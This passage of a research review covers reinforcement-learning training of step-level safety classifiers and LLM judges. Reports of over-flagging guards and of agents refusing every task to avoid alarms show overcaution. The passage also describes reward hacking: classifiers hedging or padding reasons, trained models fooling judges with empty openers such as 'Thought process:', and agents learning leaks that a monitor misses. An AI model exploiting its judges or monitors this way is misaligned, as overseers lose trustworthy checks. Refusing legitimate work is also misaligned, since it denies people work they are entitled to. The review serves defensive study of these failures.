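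StepSafe's schedule avoids rewarding over-flagging because any alarm before the first visible signal of risk loses a point. AgentDoG and ShieldAgent both flagged most safe runs in the StepSafe tests and fell to chance level on ATBench. AgentDoG was trained without any reward, so a timeliness bonus can't explain its over-flagging, and the claim that such a bonus would cause over-flagging is still a prediction.

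A developer could test directly for early flagging with pairs of runs that begin with the same steps but where only one becomes harmful. If the classifier flags a shared step, it stops the harmless run too. Gu and colleagues built such pairs for training, and a developer could hold some of them back for this test.

A classifier gains from hedging with "ask" only if the reward for asking is too high. Under StepSafe's schedule, a classifier that judges a step equally likely to be harmless or the last chance to prevent harm averages zero by continuing or stopping, and −1 by asking. If a reward instead gave 0.25 for "ask" at every step, and +1 or −1 for the other verdicts, asking would be the best choice whenever the risk was between 37.5% and 62.5%. A classifier could then collect the 0.25 without ever resolving its uncertainty.

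The StepSafe evaluation has a small gap because it counts a question as an alarm only if the classifier states a risk of at least 50 out of 100. A classifier could therefore interrupt safe runs with low-risk questions without lowering its pass rate. Training discourages this by subtracting a point for any question on a safe step, and the paper gives no sign that it happened. A developer can check by counting all questions in safe runs, regardless of the stated risk. TS-Guard's reward gave no extra credit for rating unsafe steps "controversial", although its frequent use of that rating looks like hedging.

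Surface cues are harder to catch because a classifier that relies on a good one can earn a high reward even with equal class weights. If 90% of unsafe steps and 10% of safe steps in a training set send an email, a classifier that flags every email earns an average reward of 0.8 on each class. Its step-level J on the same data is also 0.8. On a test where every step sends an email and only the recipient or the permission differs, its J would be zero. StepGen's harmless uses of the same tools reduce the reward for relying on such cues during training.

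After training, StepSafe still flagged both runs in 16.5% of the matched pairs in its test and passed both in 7.3%. A classifier that relied on the topic would make errors like these, but some of them may come from a general tendency to flag too much or too little.

A classifier can also learn what a particular dataset looks like. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, trained a guard that labels a user's request as harmful or harmless and explains why. When the harmless examples in reinforcement learning resembled those in the earlier supervised stage, the guard earned almost perfect training reward but got worse on harmless requests in the test. The team responded by adding harmless datasets that the guard had not seen before, then by balancing the categories:

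| Training | Accuracy on harmless requests | Accuracy on harmful requests | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.0 | 97.8 | 66.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with one new dataset | 75.2 | 96.0 | 71.2 |
| With seven new datasets | 87.5 | 84.3 | 71.8 |
| With balanced categories as well | 95.1 | 86.0 | 81.0 |

Going from one new dataset to seven mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Most of the overall improvement came from balancing the categories. A high training reward is therefore weak evidence that a guard works well until someone tests the guard on harmless requests from an unfamiliar source.

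### Right verdict, wrong reason

Most LLM judges learn only from a reward for the final verdict. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this the dominant method and notes that it leaves the annotators' written reasons unused. Safety guards can also be trained without a reward for their reasoning. *GSPR* (2025), for instance, rewards a guard only for the right format, safety label and risk category.

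Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured what this does to judges that choose the better of two chatbot responses. They split each human annotator's explanation into separate reasons and counted how many the judge also gave, allowing each of the judge's reasons to match only one of the human's. They then trained judges with GRPO, either on the verdict alone or on the verdict and the reasons together:

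| Training | Human reasons matched, general test | Human reasons matched, creative writing | Reasons that praise one response without comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% | 17.8% |
| Verdict only | 21.1% | 16.8% | 62.0% |
| Verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% | 0.05% |

The judge trained only on verdicts stopped citing specific evidence and relied instead on remarks about style or vague claims that one response was more detailed. The reward for verdicts would not have revealed this, because both methods earned almost the same amount of it throughout training.

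A low match with human reasons doesn't prove that a judge reasoned badly, because the judge may have found a valid reason that the annotator left out. Its written explanation may also not reflect how it reached the verdict. The increase in one-sided praise is harder to dismiss, although a language model labeled those flaws.

Verdicts improved overall along with the reasons, and the larger judge's average on two benchmarks rose from 80.3% to 84.6%. But on the safety questions in one of those benchmarks, the larger judge scored 93.6% with either method, and the smaller judge improved only from 91.7% to 93.2%. Rewarding reasons in a safety classifier is therefore justified more by making its explanations usable than by any proven gain in detection.

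At least one safety guard has produced verdicts that contradict its own explanations. Huang and colleagues found that a reward for sharing keywords with a reference explanation could give a high score to an output that labeled a request "Harmful" and then argued that it was harmless. They don't report how often this happened. They replaced this reward with one from a language model, which gives 1 point only if the output has exactly one valid label, the label is correct, and the explanation fits both the label and the reference.

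Other remedies also link the reward for reasons to the verdict. Wang and colleagues multiply a score for the reasons by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong. When they rewarded the reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. *R-Align* (2026) gives 1 point only if the verdict is right and a second model accepts the reasoning. A right verdict with rejected reasoning gets the same zero as a wrong verdict, so a classifier that starts with poor explanations may have little to learn from.

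*Judging the Justification* (2026) avoids this problem by ranking answers. An answer with the right verdict always ranks above one with the wrong verdict, and the quality of the argument decides the order when both are right or both are wrong. The order of the two responses also influenced its trained judges less. The share of cases they judged correctly in both orders was up to 14.8 points higher than for the untrained judges. A similar test for a safety classifier would change an irrelevant detail, such as the order of two unrelated tool descriptions, and check whether the verdict stays the same.

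A developer's check of the reasons can also be misleading. The 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that a test is circular if judges from the same family supply both the training reward and the final grades. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using a Qwen model for the training reward and DeepSeek-R1 to measure the result.

### Do finer rewards remove loopholes or add them?

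Per-step rewards can make cheating harder or easier. A coarse reward can't correct behavior it doesn't measure, such as whether the classifier asked or stopped. But each part added to the reward is another approximation that the classifier can learn to exploit. Gu and colleagues compared training methods and concluded that denser rewards alone don't help.

The reward for reasons in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* shows how a new loophole can arise. It scores an ordered list by average precision:

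AP = (sum, over matching reasons, of the share of the list up to that point that matches) / (number of human reasons)

Suppose a person gives two reasons for stopping the email in the mail run: the instruction came from a document, and the recipient is an outsider. If the classifier's first and third reasons match these, its score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If its second and third reasons match, the score is (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58. The score is higher when the important reasons come first, but adding reasons at the end of the list never lowers it and may raise it if one happens to match. The team limited the length of the list in testing but not in training, so the classifier could in principle pad its list during training, though the team doesn't report this.

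*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of padding in a setting close to a safety classifier's job. The paper's model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an agent's tool call, citing features such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. The rules cover 124,416 situations, and a program can work out exactly which features matter in each. The true score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of necessary features that are cited), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

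The team trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 updates with seven kinds of flawed verifier. The exact program measured the true score but did not affect training. The starting score was 0.73.

| What the reward checked | True score after training | Score according to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0.84 and 0.91 in two runs | The same |
| Only whether the decision was right | 0.71 | 1.00 |
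| Whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Recall without precision | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| The exact score, with 15% random errors in reading each citation | 0.68 and 0.65 in two runs | Lower than the true score |
| The exact score, with a language model reading the citations | 0.87 | Close to the true score |

In one late explanation, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. The precision was 3/8 and the recall was 1, so the true score before penalties was 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375 = 0.55. A reward that checks only whether the cited features are enough gives this explanation full marks. When only the decision was rewarded, almost every answer soon had the right decision, so all answers in a group received the same reward and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 updates.

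In this experiment, an accurate fine-grained reward did far better than a coarse one, but a flawed fine-grained reward did slightly worse than the coarse one. The second comparison is fragile. When the team repeated the work with other models and software, the "enough features" reward lowered the true score in all ten runs, clearly in seven. But the drop was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and in one repeat the decision-only reward lowered the score just as much.

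A test before training predicted which rewards would cause trouble. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote pairs of explanations whose true scores they knew and counted how often each flawed reward scored the worse one higher. The decision-only reward did so 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the "enough features" reward did so 21% of the time. They also recorded whether each reward's scores were too high or too low on average. Rewards that scored too high led to padding, while those that scored too low mostly wasted training.

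Developers of safety classifiers could run the same check on a reward for explanations by writing some precise explanations, some padded ones and some wrong ones. They should also subtract points when an explanation gives irrelevant reasons.

### Training an agent against the classifier

A developer can also use a finished classifier's verdicts to reward an agent during training. The classifier stays fixed while the agent changes. Training reinforces whatever the classifier labels safe, so the agent can exploit the classifier's errors.

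*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from training a model to solve problems. A language model judged each answer against the correct one and supplied the reward. The trained model's answers collapsed into empty openers such as "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. Some strong judges accepted that phrase in 60% to 90% of cases. The team then retrained a judge on its original 160,000 examples plus 20,000 answers cut off after the first sentence and labeled wrong. The new judge accepted almost none of the tested openers and still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers.

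Which error will training exploit first? Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that it depends on the model as well as the judge. They define a pattern's exposure as

exposure = (answers per training step) × (share of answers that use the pattern) × (chance that the judge accepts it)

Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics in 36 GRPO runs with seven judges and 14 empty answer patterns. The model almost never produced these patterns naturally, so the researchers planted them in its earlier training data at different rates. In all 12 runs where the model exploited the judge, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most readily in only six of those runs.

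Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where honest answers rarely earned a reward and GRPO therefore gave each accepted trick about 2.6 times as much credit. A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs, while one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one of three. When the team blocked the winning pattern in two runs, another pattern took over only 10 or 20 training steps later than the original had. The experiments used one small model and known tricks, and runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

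Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested finer-grained judging in medicine and science. A judge checked each response against a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models checked the same criteria without affecting training. The researchers tracked the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit and measured how many all three panel members rejected:

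| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

The judge wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally often. It accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited something the response had not stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many. A stronger judge also could not make up for bad criteria. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, judges using the criteria preferred the trained model while judges without them preferred the original, because training had made responses more complete but less accurate and less concise.

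None of these studies trained an agent against a step-level safety classifier, so any conclusion drawn from them about that setup is a prediction. A developer could use the exposure formula to look for trouble in advance. Suppose an agent leaks records by email in 2% of runs and through a shared folder in 0.5%. If the classifier misses 5% of the email leaks and 60% of the folder leaks, 1,000 runs produce one unpunished leak by email and three by folder. The folder is the more urgent problem, although the agent uses it less often. An ordinary miss rate, measured on recorded runs from other agents, wouldn't show this.

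Making the classifier stricter helps only up to a point. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend rewards that are too low over ones that are too high, which for a safety classifier means tolerating more false alarms. But an agent can avoid every alarm by refusing every task, so the developer also has to reward useful work. That gives the agent a reason to find actions that finish the task and evade the classifier.

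The classifier also becomes a less reliable monitor for any agent trained against it. Training removes the violations the classifier catches and leaves those it misses, so its earlier miss rate no longer applies to that agent. The developer needs either a second monitor that wasn't used in the reward, preferably from a different model family, or people to read a sample of the runs the classifier passed.
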